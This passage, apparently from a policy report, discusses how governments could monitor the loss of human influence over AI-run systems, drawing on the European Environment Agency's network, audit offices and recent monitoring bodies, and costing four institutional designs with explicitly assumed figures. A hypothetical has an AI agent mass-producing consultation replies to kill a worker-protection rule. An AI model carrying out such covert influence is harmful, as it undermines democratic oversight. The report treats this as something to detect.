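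The second body also needs a right to the records. In July 2026 GAO couldn't fully assess the reorganisation of the government's personnel office because the office refused to supply documents or answer written questions, as MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* reports. GAO had only slightly more success with the Education Department's research arm, which includes the education statistics agency. It found that the research arm had shrunk from 192 people to 22 in a year and had published a legally required report 11 months late, according to Education Week's *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (2026). The department replied that GAO had ignored its successes in building a leaner agency. Officials generally wouldn't answer GAO's questions about cancelled contracts, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking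 of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*. One of those contracts had supported scientific peer review, so a government can weaken peer review and outside audit at the same time.

A national audit office could keep a small team that has access to the monitor's raw data on human influence and recalculates one or two indicators each year. This would cost much less than a second monitor and would preserve some of the skills needed to restart the monitoring. The team would catch mistakes in calculation better than mistakes in the data, since it would use the same records as the monitor.

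### The incentive to find a problem

Most of these remedies assume that outsiders will press a monitor to play down bad news, but the monitor may also have reasons to exaggerate it. A body that exists to track the loss of human influence would find it easier to defend its budget if influence were falling, and the people who apply to work there would probably be more worried than average. Neither OTA nor the EUMC provides clear evidence of this, and the EUMC's critics accused it of the opposite. But the incentive is strong enough to plan for, especially where the monitor has to choose between reasonable definitions. When the law firm in the earlier example replaced £200,000 of wages with a £50,000 AI subscription, a monitor worried about its next budget would have reason to count £200,000 as the AI share.

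The monitor could limit this temptation by choosing its definitions before it sees the results and publishing the main alternatives alongside them. Like OTA's, its founding law could require it to look for benefits as well as harms, so it would also report when a court or a company gave decisions back to people. The government could keep the monitor's budget the same whether human influence rises or falls. An outside body could check the monitor's old warnings against what happened later. If the monitor warned in 2030 that benefits staff would soon stop overruling their software, and in 2035 they still changed as many decisions as before, the next report should include this.

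## The European Environment Agency and its network of national bodies

The European Environment Agency (EEA) is probably the best working example of a hub and network. Its staff in Copenhagen assess the state of Europe's air, water, wildlife and climate, while national bodies in 38 countries collect much of the data. If the agency closed, as OTA did, those bodies would still have their instruments and records, but somebody else would have to combine the records.

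### A hub that depends on its members

A 1990 regulation created the European Environment Agency and Eionet, the network through which countries send the agency data and expertise. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Environment Agency (EEA)* (2018), the regulation requires the agency to supply "objective, reliable and comparable information" that helps governments protect the environment, judge whether their measures work and keep the public informed.

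Each country nominates and pays for a national focal point, an expert or small team that coordinates its contribution. Most focal points work in an environment ministry or environment agency. Countries also nominate specialists in subjects such as water or noise, who used to work through national reference centres. The European Environment Agency's *Profiles of the Eionet groups* (2021) describes the expert groups that began work in January 2022, whose members link the national and European levels.

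The agency also pays groups of outside institutions, called topic centres, to process data and write reports, which lets it use specialists without employing them. openresearch.amsterdam's *European Environment Information and Observation Network Eionet* lists seven topic centres, on subjects such as biodiversity, the circular economy and human health. The European Commission found that the centres cost less than market prices, partly because the institutions covered 10% of the cost themselves.

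A management board approves the agency's work programme and budget, appoints its director and chooses the topic centres. It has one representative from each member country, two from the Commission and two designated by the European Parliament. Countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Switzerland, take part without a vote.

This arrangement gives countries a reason to cooperate, because they help decide what the agency asks of them. But it also creates conflicts of interest. Some institutions that work in topic centres also act as focal points or supply board members, so they may influence decisions about their own funding. The governments on the board are also responsible for much of what the agency reports on. A monitor of human influence with a similar board would need safeguards to prevent governments from holding back its findings.

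### From a street to a European indicator

Suppose a station beside a busy road in Milan measures nitrogen dioxide, a gas from engines that irritates the lungs. Its readings pass through several hands before they contribute to a European figure:

| Step | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the air | A city or regional station | The operator calibrates the instrument and removes faulty readings |
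| Keep stations comparable | A national reference laboratory | The Commission's Joint Research Centre has national laboratories measure the same gases and compares their results |
| Send the data | A national authority, hourly for provisional readings and within nine months of the year's end for checked ones | The agency's software looks for missing or implausible values |
| Combine the countries' data | The agency and a topic centre | Specialists ask the country about odd values, and the country corrects any mistakes |
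| Publish the data and indicators | The agency | Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation |
| Decide whether the country has broken the law | The Commission | The EU's Court of Justice |

EU law sets the method for measuring air quality, the minimum number of stations and the rules for placing them. The European Environment Agency's *Single programming document 2026-2028* names a 2011 Commission decision as the legal basis for its air-quality reporting system. The agency publishes the results through a data portal, a tool for comparing cities and a phone app, according to its *Consolidated annual activity report 2024* (2025).

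The agency's software can detect when a month of readings is missing, but not when a city has put its station in a quiet side street. EU rules therefore require some stations to be placed where people breathe the most polluted air. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case from Brussels, that residents can ask a national court to review where the stations are placed.

Countries also report emissions calculated from data such as fuel sales and vehicle tests, which can be checked against measured pollution. In the 2000s, nitrogen dioxide beside many European roads fell more slowly than the calculated emissions, largely because diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in official tests. Without the roadside measurements, people would have had much less reason to doubt the tests.

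Even with complete and accurate data, an agency has to decide what an indicator should show. The EU's current limit for fine particles is a yearly average of 25 micrograms per cubic metre, while the World Health Organization recommends no more than 5. A city with an average of 12 complies with the EU limit but has more than twice the recommended maximum. The share of Europeans reported as breathing "unhealthy" air depends heavily on which threshold the agency uses.

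### What the budget leaves out

The agency received a core EU subsidy of €36.3 million each year from 2012 to 2016. Contributions from non-EU members and money for particular projects brought its total budget to €50.5 million in 2016. It had 208 staff that year, nine fewer than in 2012.

Nearly all the budget's growth over those years came from project money, including payments for land monitoring under Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. This let the agency take on new work while its core subsidy stayed the same. But it had to keep separate accounts and hire people on fixed-term contracts, so it risked losing their expertise when the contracts ended.

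The budget also excludes what countries spend on taking part. Consultants working for the European Commission estimated this at about €15 million a year, but the estimate is very uncertain because few countries had the figures available. Adding roughly €50 million for the agency and its topic centres brings the total to about €65 million, so nearly a quarter of the cost didn't appear in the agency's accounts.

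Even the €15 million covers only the contributions of board members, focal points and national experts. It appears to leave out the monitoring stations, which countries would need anyway to comply with EU law. The hub looks cheap partly because others pay for most of the measurement. Few governments have a comparable network for monitoring human influence over AI-run systems, so somebody would first have to pay for regular samples of decisions in courts, benefits offices and banks.

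The European Environment Agency reports that its EU subsidy normally rises by 2% a year, or about 8% over four years, but salary adjustments for 2022 to 2025 came to 19%. The Commission has repeatedly added money to cover the difference, including €555,000 in the draft budget for 2026. Even so, staff and premises take a growing share of the budget, leaving less for the agency's other work. New laws have also brought money for specialists but hardly any for support staff.

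For 2026 the agency has assigned €15.9 million and the equivalent of 64 full-time staff to sustainability, one of its three main areas of work. This area covers waste, finance and long-term trends, as well as the main report on Europe's environment, which combines evidence from all the agency's subjects. These figures therefore give a rough idea of what a central assessment can cost once others have collected most of the data.

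### The evaluations of 2018 and 2024

The Commission's 2018 evaluation covered mid-2012 to the end of 2016. The consultants conducted 83 interviews, three targeted surveys, two large workshops, eight case studies and a public consultation, which received only 51 responses. Because most of this work took place after the period ended, participants tended to talk about more recent events.

The European Commission concluded that the agency and Eionet had met their main objectives, and that those objectives were still relevant. From 2014 to 2016 the agency completed 85% of its planned outputs. Completion ranged from 100% for reporting on the overall state of the environment to 48% for urban areas, land and soil, where data arrived late or the agency lacked staff.

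The European Commission also judged the agency efficient, but had little evidence for this. The agency's records didn't show how much money and staff time went into particular products, and there was no similar body to compare it with. The consultants couldn't put a value on the benefits either, though they thought the benefits very likely far exceeded the costs. The evidence was better for data reporting, where the agency handled growing amounts of data while its computing costs stayed stable.

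The Commission had its own interests in the agency it was judging, since it has seats on the agency's board, helps set its budget and is one of the main users of its work. Commission officials mostly wanted data and indicators from the agency, while member countries put more weight on analysis. Countries also valued the agency's forecasting, but Commission officials were more sceptical, mainly because it might overlap with their own. An evaluation commissioned by the countries might have set different priorities.

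The European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Environment Agency* (2024) covers 2017 to 2021. Its main conclusion was that the agency's mandate was fit for purpose and its work relevant and effective. The EEA Scientific Committee, which advises the agency, welcomed this conclusion in its opinion on the evaluation, but shared the concern that the method for assessing efficiency was inadequate. The main weakness of the 2018 evaluation had therefore apparently not been fixed.

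The European Environment Agency says that in 2024 it delivered 97% of its key reports and spent 100% of its budget. Neither figure shows whether anyone used the reports or whether the agency could have produced them for less. Its management board has asked for measures that better capture efficiency, use and effect.

The EEA Scientific Committee also complained that evaluating 2017–2021 in 2024 had made some recommendations redundant or irrelevant. For example, an evaluator who looked only at those years would have assessed the network as it was before the new expert groups began work. The period also covered two multi-year work programmes, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults public to evaluate performance of EEA* reports. The 2018 evaluation also covered two programmes, which made it harder to compare results with plans.

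### Overlap with the Commission's scientists

Both evaluations found unclear roles and some overlap between the agency and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In 2018 the Commission described their missions as "not much different" and reported some duplicated work and missed opportunities, for instance on freshwater and land use. The agency and several Commission departments, including the Joint Research Centre, had formed a group in 2015 to divide up such work. The group improved cooperation, but the 2024 evaluation still recommended better coordination.

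Overlap can be worthwhile if each body works independently and they compare results. This overlap seems to have been mostly accidental, so it offered less protection than two planned assessments would have. The division of labour over air quality is clearer, because the Joint Research Centre compares laboratories while the agency processes the countries' data. A hub for monitoring human influence would need similar agreements with statistical offices, including on which measurements to duplicate deliberately.

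### A main report that arrives after the election

Every five years, the agency must publish a report on the state of Europe's environment. The 2015 and 2025 editions each appeared in the year after a European election, when a new Commission had already set many of its priorities. The 2024 evaluation recommended aligning the report more closely with the political cycle. The EEA Scientific Committee saw value in informing a new political agenda, but pointed out that governments also need evidence later, when they check whether policies are working. The committee wanted the report to become a digital platform with more frequent updates.

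The European Environment Agency calls the next edition of its report *Europe's environment 2029*, and the next European election is also in 2029. A monitor of human influence could likewise update its data every year and publish a full assessment before each election. Politicians might accuse it of campaigning, so it should set the publication date years ahead, before anyone knows whether the results will help or embarrass the government.

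### Why countries send their data

EU law requires countries to report much of the information the agency uses. The European Commission counted 136 reporting duties in environmental and climate law. The agency handled the whole process for 55, from guidance to published reports, and part of it for another 34. It did no more than store the reports for 24 and had no role in the remaining 23. It fully handled 24 of the 32 duties on air but none of the 19 on waste, where Eurostat produces the main statistics.

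Legal duties also affect what the agency does when money is short. The reports it postponed or cancelled from 2014 to 2016 weren't directly related to reporting duties. A 2013 climate law gave the agency a specific role, and the agency provided extensive support. A law on invasive species that took effect in 2015 didn't mention the agency, so the EU's budget authorities refused the agency's request for more money to help with reporting. The agency did get involved later, and it now runs a portal on invasive species.

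Countries have agreed within Eionet to share other data voluntarily, such as measurements of water quality in rivers and lakes and lists of nationally protected areas. In return, they get technical help and can see how they compare with their neighbours. A government that finds the reporting too much work, or dislikes the comparison, can send less without breaking the law.

When a country reports late, the agency can remind it, offer help, use older figures or publish without the country's data, but it can't impose a penalty. If EU law requires the data, the Commission can start legal proceedings that may end in a fine, but these often take years. The threat of proceedings is therefore more useful for getting a country to build a reporting system than for obtaining one missing file.

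EU climate law has a quicker remedy when a country doesn't send its greenhouse gas figures in time, which is that the Commission may estimate them in consultation with that country. This keeps the European total complete, and a government that expects an unflattering estimate has a reason to send its own data. But estimates can also hide a problem. Suppose staff in nine countries change 6% of the recommendations that software makes on benefit claims, while staff in a tenth change only 1%. If the tenth country sends nothing and the hub assumes it resembles the others, the hub will report an average of 6%. That is close to the true average of 5.5%, but it hides the country with the least human influence. A hub should label every estimate and name the country that didn't report.

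The agency has also published scores for how punctually and completely each country sends a core set of data. Like UN Women's scorecard, these show who is lagging. A focal point could use a poor score to persuade a minister to pay for better reporting. But a high score doesn't show that the measurements are right, because a country can send every reading on time from badly placed stations.

It is hard to tell how much the scores have improved reporting, because the law also required much of the scored data. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing voluntary data that the agency scored with voluntary data that it didn't. The comparison would be worth making before anyone sets up a network to monitor human influence, since that network would probably have to rely on voluntary reports at first.

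### A subject with no agreed measure or reporting law

A subject can go decades without a reporting law. The EU adopted a Soil Monitoring Directive only in 2025, 31 years after the agency opened. The Commission had withdrawn an earlier proposal for an EU soil law in 2014 because several governments opposed it, and its 2018 list of reporting duties had no separate category for soil. Yet soil is much easier to measure than human influence, because a laboratory can weigh the carbon in a sample.

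Air-quality monitoring suggests a way to develop a measure of human influence. EU rules let a station use an instrument other than the official reference method if tests show that the two give equivalent results. For human influence, the reference method could be experienced staff redoing decisions. Researchers could then test whether a cheaper indicator, such as how often staff overrule the software, gives equivalent results.

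That testing should come before any reporting law, because a law passed first could commit every country to a poor measure for years. But without a law, the governments that have handed over the most decisions may decline to take part, so reporting would eventually have to be compulsory. The law would also need to deal with confidentiality rules that stop agencies from sharing records.

The network would have to be wider than Eionet. An environment ministry can often get air and water data from bodies that it funds or works with regularly, but a focal point in a digital ministry would have much less authority over judges, tax officials and broadcasters. The environment agency had limited contact with officials outside environmental and climate policy. When the European Commission reviewed how countries applied environmental law, some of the national authorities that checked its drafts didn't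 belong to Eionet. The Commission reports that the two groups sometimes gave contradictory advice about which indicators to use. A network on human influence would therefore need contacts in each main field, and somebody with authority to settle their disagreements.

### Four years before the work began

The agency's founding regulation dates from 1990, but it could start work only in 1994, after governments had decided where to put it, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)800* (2003). Pollution had already been a problem for decades, so the late start probably mattered less than it would for AI. If the United States had founded a monitor of human influence in September 2023, when the Census Bureau added AI to its fortnightly business survey, and the monitor had also taken four years to open, it would still have been more than a year from starting work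 in July 2026. By then, firms' use of AI had roughly tripled. Once open, the monitor could have used the Census Bureau's adoption figures for the years it had missed, but it could not have gone back to test how carefully staff reviewed the software's decisions in 2023.

A new body need not take four years to start work, because a dispute over location is avoidable. The founding law could name a city, or an existing institution could host the monitor until governments agree on one. UN Women began work about six months after the General Assembly created it, because it took over four bodies that already had staff and offices. Changing an existing network can also be quick. The environment agency's board endorsed the new expert groups in September 2021, and they started work the following January, though planning had begun earlier.

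A monitor could save more time by starting to collect data before its permanent organisation is set up. A national statistical office could recruit a few courts and benefits offices and keep samples of their decisions, with a record of what the software recommended and what the staff decided. The new organisation could analyse these samples later, even if it defined human influence differently by then.

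The founding law would also have to leave room for change. The environment agency's regulation doesn't mention climate policy, but its wording was broad enough for the agency to take up the subject. The regulation didn't, however, guarantee money for new tasks, as the agency found with invasive species and Copernicus. Governments could give a monitor of human influence a similarly broad mandate and a small reserve for new measurements, so that it wouldn't need a new law each time AI spread to another kind of decision.

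## Six indicators under four arrangements: a worked comparison

Suppose a parliamentary democracy of 20 million people wants to track six of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. It has a statistical office, a media regulator, a financial supervisor, a court administration and a public register of lobbyists. Every figure about this country is an assumption, but real monitoring bodies created since 2015 give some idea of the likely costs and delays.

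| Indicator | What somebody would have to count | Existing body closest to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income, with AI's share separated | Wages, profits and what firms pay for AI | Statistical office |
| Major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | A sample of large investments, closures and rounds of dismissals, with what the software recommended and what managers changed | None |
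| Unsupervised AI spending | Payments that an AI system made and no person individually approved | Financial supervisor |
| AI-made share of widely consumed content | The origin of the 1,000 most-viewed items each month | Media regulator |
| AI's role in law-making and courts | A sample of amendments and rulings, with the software's draft beside the final text | Parliament's staff and the court administration |
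| AI's part in lobbying | Lobbyists' submissions, matched to AI spending and to the amendments that passed | None on its own |

The lobbying indicator is a cross-domain signal. Suppose a delivery company gives an AI agent a monthly budget to lobby against a rule requiring a manager to approve every dismissal. The agent writes 400 differently worded replies to a public consultation and drafts several amendments. Members' staff use AI to summarise the replies, and parliament drops the rule.

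The lobbying register would list one lobbyist and two meetings. The financial supervisor would have records of some ordinary software payments, and the officials running the consultation would report strong public interest. Somebody would have to match the payments to the consultation replies, and the replies to the vote, to find out how small a part people had played.

### What recent monitoring bodies cost

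Britain's Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), which checks whether public authorities meet their environmental duties, gives some idea of how long it takes to set up a dedicated body. According to its *First Annual Report and Accounts 2021/22* (2022), the OEP had a chair-designate from February 2021 and operated in interim form from July. The act creating it became law in November, and its main powers for England took effect in January 2022. It published its first monitoring report that May, 15 months after the chair's appointment (Office for Environmental Protection, 2022). But that report assessed progress on an existing government plan, whereas a monitor of human influence would have to develop new measures first.

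In *2022 Statement on the Budget of the Office for Environmental Protection*, Eustice (2022), then environment secretary, announced a basic budget of £7.1 million for the OEP in 2022–23, with another £4.4 million for set-up costs. The OEP could have up to 71 posts that year, so the basic budget came to about £100,000 a post, or roughly €120,000. The true figure was slightly higher, because Northern Ireland's contribution was still under discussion.

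The Netherlands used a lead agency. Its governing parties promised an algorithm supervisor in December 2021, partly because of a scandal over childcare benefits. According to the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), many of the experts it then consulted said that no single supervisor could cover all algorithms. The government therefore left other regulators' powers intact and set up a unit inside the data-protection authority to look for risks that cut across sectors.

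The unit opened in January 2023 with €1 million for the year, and its budget was due to reach €3.6 million in 2026. It published its first report in July 2023 and planned two a year from then on, according to the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). The first report came about 19 months after the promise but only six or seven months after the unit opened.

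The European Digital Media Observatory, which works on disinformation, is a hub and network, with a central platform and 14 hubs that cover every EU country and Norway, according to FFG's *Digital Europe Programme Topic Infosheet*. The European Commission's *Commission launches call for the continuation of the European Digital Media Observatory* (2025) offers up to €2.56 million for the central work. The hubs need separate money. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the grants, invites bids in its *European Digital Media Observatory* to cover areas where funding was ending in 2024 and 2025. A network can therefore lose a member because a grant runs out.

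A body that only assesses other people's evidence can start faster. The UN created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 (Minkara) and had confirmed its 40 members by February (SpaceDaily). The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

### The same country under four arrangements

The dedicated observatory would collect most of its own data. Under the lead-agency arrangement, the statistical office would write a common set of questions, and other agencies would have a legal duty to answer them. The hub would be a small new body with its own board and statute.

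The cost estimates use the OEP's cost of €120,000 a post. The observatory would have 60 posts, the hub 25 and the statistical office's unit 25. The hub would spend another €1 million on premises and administration. Collecting the data would cost €4 million through existing agencies and €6 million for the observatory, which would need its own samples. Eight agencies would each assign half a post to working with the lead agency or the hub.

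The timetables assume that parliament takes a year to pass a law and that collecting the first data takes another year. The observatory would need six months in between to hire people and build its samples. The hub could do this in interim form while parliament debated, as the OEP did. The statistical office could spend six months agreeing the questions and then start under its existing powers, with the reporting duty added later.

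| (all figures assumed) | Dedicated observatory | Existing agencies, no coordinator | Lead agency with a reporting duty | Small hub and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Mostly its own staff | Each agency, in its own field | Each agency, using common questions | Each agency, using the hub's definitions |
| Legal power | New statute to demand records | Each agency's existing powers | Statistics law, plus a duty on agencies to answer | Agencies' existing powers, plus a law letting them share records with the hub |
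| Indicators covered | Six, with weak access to courts | About three | Six | Six |
| Who would notice the lobbying signal | Its analysts | Nobody, except by luck | The office's analysts, if they have time | The hub's analysts |
| Who could silence it | Parliament, by closing it or cutting its budget | Each agency's head, for that agency's part | The head of the statistical office, or the minister responsible for it | Parliament, by closing the hub; agencies, by sending nothing |
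| One-off set-up cost | €5 million | None | €0.5 million | €2 million |
| Yearly cost | €13.2 million | €2 million | €7.5 million | €8.5 million |
| Time to first joint report | 30 months | Never | 18 months | 24 months |

Leaving the agencies without a coordinator would cost little, mainly because half the work wouldn't get done. The media regulator could publish an excellent series on AI-made content, but nobody would have a reason to match it to other series. Nobody would count the corporate decisions, because no agency covers them.

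The observatory is at a disadvantage in getting data from the courts. Judges have good reason to keep their drafts from outsiders, and a statute that forced them to hand drafts over might not survive a legal challenge. The court administration could take the sample itself and send only the results. The lead agency and the hub could both work this way, but an observatory meant to collect its own data would have to give up some of its independence to rely on the court administration's results.

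A monitor's founding rules, as well as the type of arrangement, determine who could silence it. Italy's labour ministry created an observatory on AI at work by decree, with no new money and unpaid members (Ministero del lavoro e delle politiche sociali, 2025). The minister presides over it, or chooses who does, and appoints the members of its committees. A steering committee approves the results that fit the observatory's strategy, and the minister can remove experts who repeatedly miss its targets. The observatory's tasks include tracking how far AI replaces workers, but also promoting AI in the industries it identifies. The observatory may do good work, but a finding the minister disliked could stall in the steering committee, leaving the minister little need to suppress it.

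### How the choice depends on the assumptions

For the delivery company's campaign to be reported, a monitor has to get the records, someone has to put them together, and the finding has to reach the public. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a rough comparison of the four arrangements. The probabilities are guesses, so the useful result is how the ranking changes when one of the guesses changes.

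| Assumed chance | Dedicated observatory | No coordinator | Lead agency | Hub and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records are available | 70% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Somebody puts them together | 80% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| The finding reaches the public | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| **All three** | **45%** | **4%** | **34%** | **45%** |
| All three, with a hostile government | 17% | 3% | 14% | 22% |
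| All three, without a data-sharing law | 13% | 4% | 25% | 19% |

Under the starting assumptions, the hub does as well as the observatory for about two-thirds of the yearly cost. The lead agency does worse mainly because the statistical office has other duties, and its director could move the lobbying analysts to inflation when prices jump. If the law reserved those analysts for this work and the chance of combining the records rose to 80%, the lead agency would also reach 45%, for €1 million a year less than the hub. The choice between the hub and the lead agency therefore depends heavily on whether the office would keep its analysts on this work.

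**Under a hostile government**, the hub and network does best. The table's assumed chance of publication falls to 30% for the observatory and the lead agency, 40% for the hub and 60% for the separate agencies. The hub keeps an advantage only because its members would still have their data if the government closed the hub. If they had also published their figures, a university could finish the assessment.

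A separate statute also helps, because it makes any attempt to abolish the body public. On 9 December 2025 Slovakia's parliament passed a law to replace the whistleblower protection office with one under direct government control. The old office had recently fined the interior minister, whose ministry proposed the law, according to EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Government Abolishes Whistleblower Protection Office, Alarming EU and Civil Society*. People protested across the country, and the Constitutional Court suspended the law eight days after the vote, as International IDEA's *Constitutional Court provisionally suspends abolition of Whistleblower Protection Office* (2025) reports. To close a unit inside a statistical office, a minister might only need to reassign its staff, which would give a court much less to review.

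**Without a data-sharing law**, the lead agency does best if it is the statistical office. The table's figures are for an office that already has tax and payroll records, as the ONS does, so its chance of getting the records falls only to 60%. The hub's chance falls to 30%, because agencies could send it totals but not the company records it would need to match AI spending to lobbying. The observatory's falls to 20%, since it would depend on volunteers. The result would be different if the lead were a media or data-protection regulator, which wouldn't hold the tax records.

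**If the indicators prove wrong after two years**, the dedicated observatory compares somewhat better. Suppose boards have been changing a few words of every AI recommendation, so the measure of corporate decisions has recorded a lot of human influence where there was little. The observatory could retrain its own interviewers in perhaps six months. A lead agency or hub might need 18 months, because eight agencies would have to agree on the new measure and change their systems. When UN Women revised its scorecard, for example, it held dozens of meetings with the bodies it scores.

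But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and this is easier when several agencies use different measures. The observatory would also have spent about €31 million by then, compared with €19 million for the hub and €15.5 million for the lead agency. Its advantage in repairs is worth the extra money only if the indicators are likely to need replacing often. They may well in the early years, unless small trials have already weeded out the bad ones.

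**If AI advances very fast**, the lead agency is the best choice. If the share of decisions that AI makes doubled every year, then by the first joint report it would be 2.8 times its starting level under the lead agency, four times under the hub and 5.7 times under the observatory. After four years, the time the European Environment Agency took to start work, it would be 16 times its starting level. A first report that came this late might be accurate but describe a change that is hard to reverse.

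The lead agency could also publish a partial report from existing data within about seven months, as the Dutch unit did. If that is too slow, separate agencies can add questions to surveys already under way, though somebody would still have to combine the answers.

A new body can save some time by starting before its law passes. The British government funded the interim OEP from July 2021, while Parliament was still debating the bill, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2021). An interim hub could agree definitions and recruit agencies, but it could not force anyone to supply data. If the country expects both fast AI and a hostile government at some point, it could start with the statistical office and move the overall assessment to a hub once the hub has a statute.

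### Signs of failure within two years

Some problems would be apparent from the founding documents. If a minister or a company has to approve the results, outsiders should expect some to go unpublished. Funding can raise similar doubts. Geese (2025), a member of the European Parliament, points out in the parliamentary question *Conflict of interest of the European Digital Media Observatory* that the observatory helps choose projects for a media fund that received €25 million from Google. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but a monitor of human influence with similar ties to an AI company would struggle to convince people that its findings were independent.

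Staffing would take longer to judge. About a quarter of the OEP's first 50.7 full-time-equivalent staff were on loan, which is reasonable for a body a few months old. If a monitor still depended on borrowed analysts after two years, it could lose them in the next crisis.

By the end of the first year, outsiders could check which agencies had failed to report. The number of reports is a poor measure of how complete the reporting is, as the Dutch government's public register of algorithms shows. The register grew from more than 235 entries in December 2023 to 675 at the start of 2025, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette. Yet in February 2025 the data-protection authority concluded that registration was still too incomplete to give an adequate view of the riskier systems. The ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025)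 reports that central government bodies had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

*Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (MLex, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the authority was still worried about slow progress and found that organisations often mislabelled AI systems as algorithms. A monitor should therefore estimate how many systems or decisions are missing from its records, as well as count those it has. If the same agencies miss two deadlines in a row without consequence, the reporting duty isn't working.

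Money problems may first affect work that readers don't see. A monitor short of funds could keep publishing a polished annual report but stop having experienced staff redo decisions. The law requires the OEP to state in its accounts whether the government gave it enough money for its functions, and a similar duty would give outsiders an early warning. They would still need to judge the claim, because most agencies would like a larger budget. The Dutch authority, for example, had about €53.5 million for all its work in 2026 and wanted €69 million, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA sets its course for 2026–2028 with three strategic priorities*. A list of the measurements that the monitor had dropped would be better evidence of underfunding.

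The first joint report would show whether anyone was combining the data. If it had a chapter from each agency but no finding that required records from two of them, the country would be paying for a coordinator and getting little benefit from it. A report without bad news would be harder to interpret, because human influence might be holding up or the monitor might be missing a decline. An audit office could test the monitor by asking it to use the agencies' records to reconstruct an old lobbying campaign that investigators had already pieced together. If the monitor couldn't do so when it knew what to look for, it would be unlikely to notice the delivery company's campaign.
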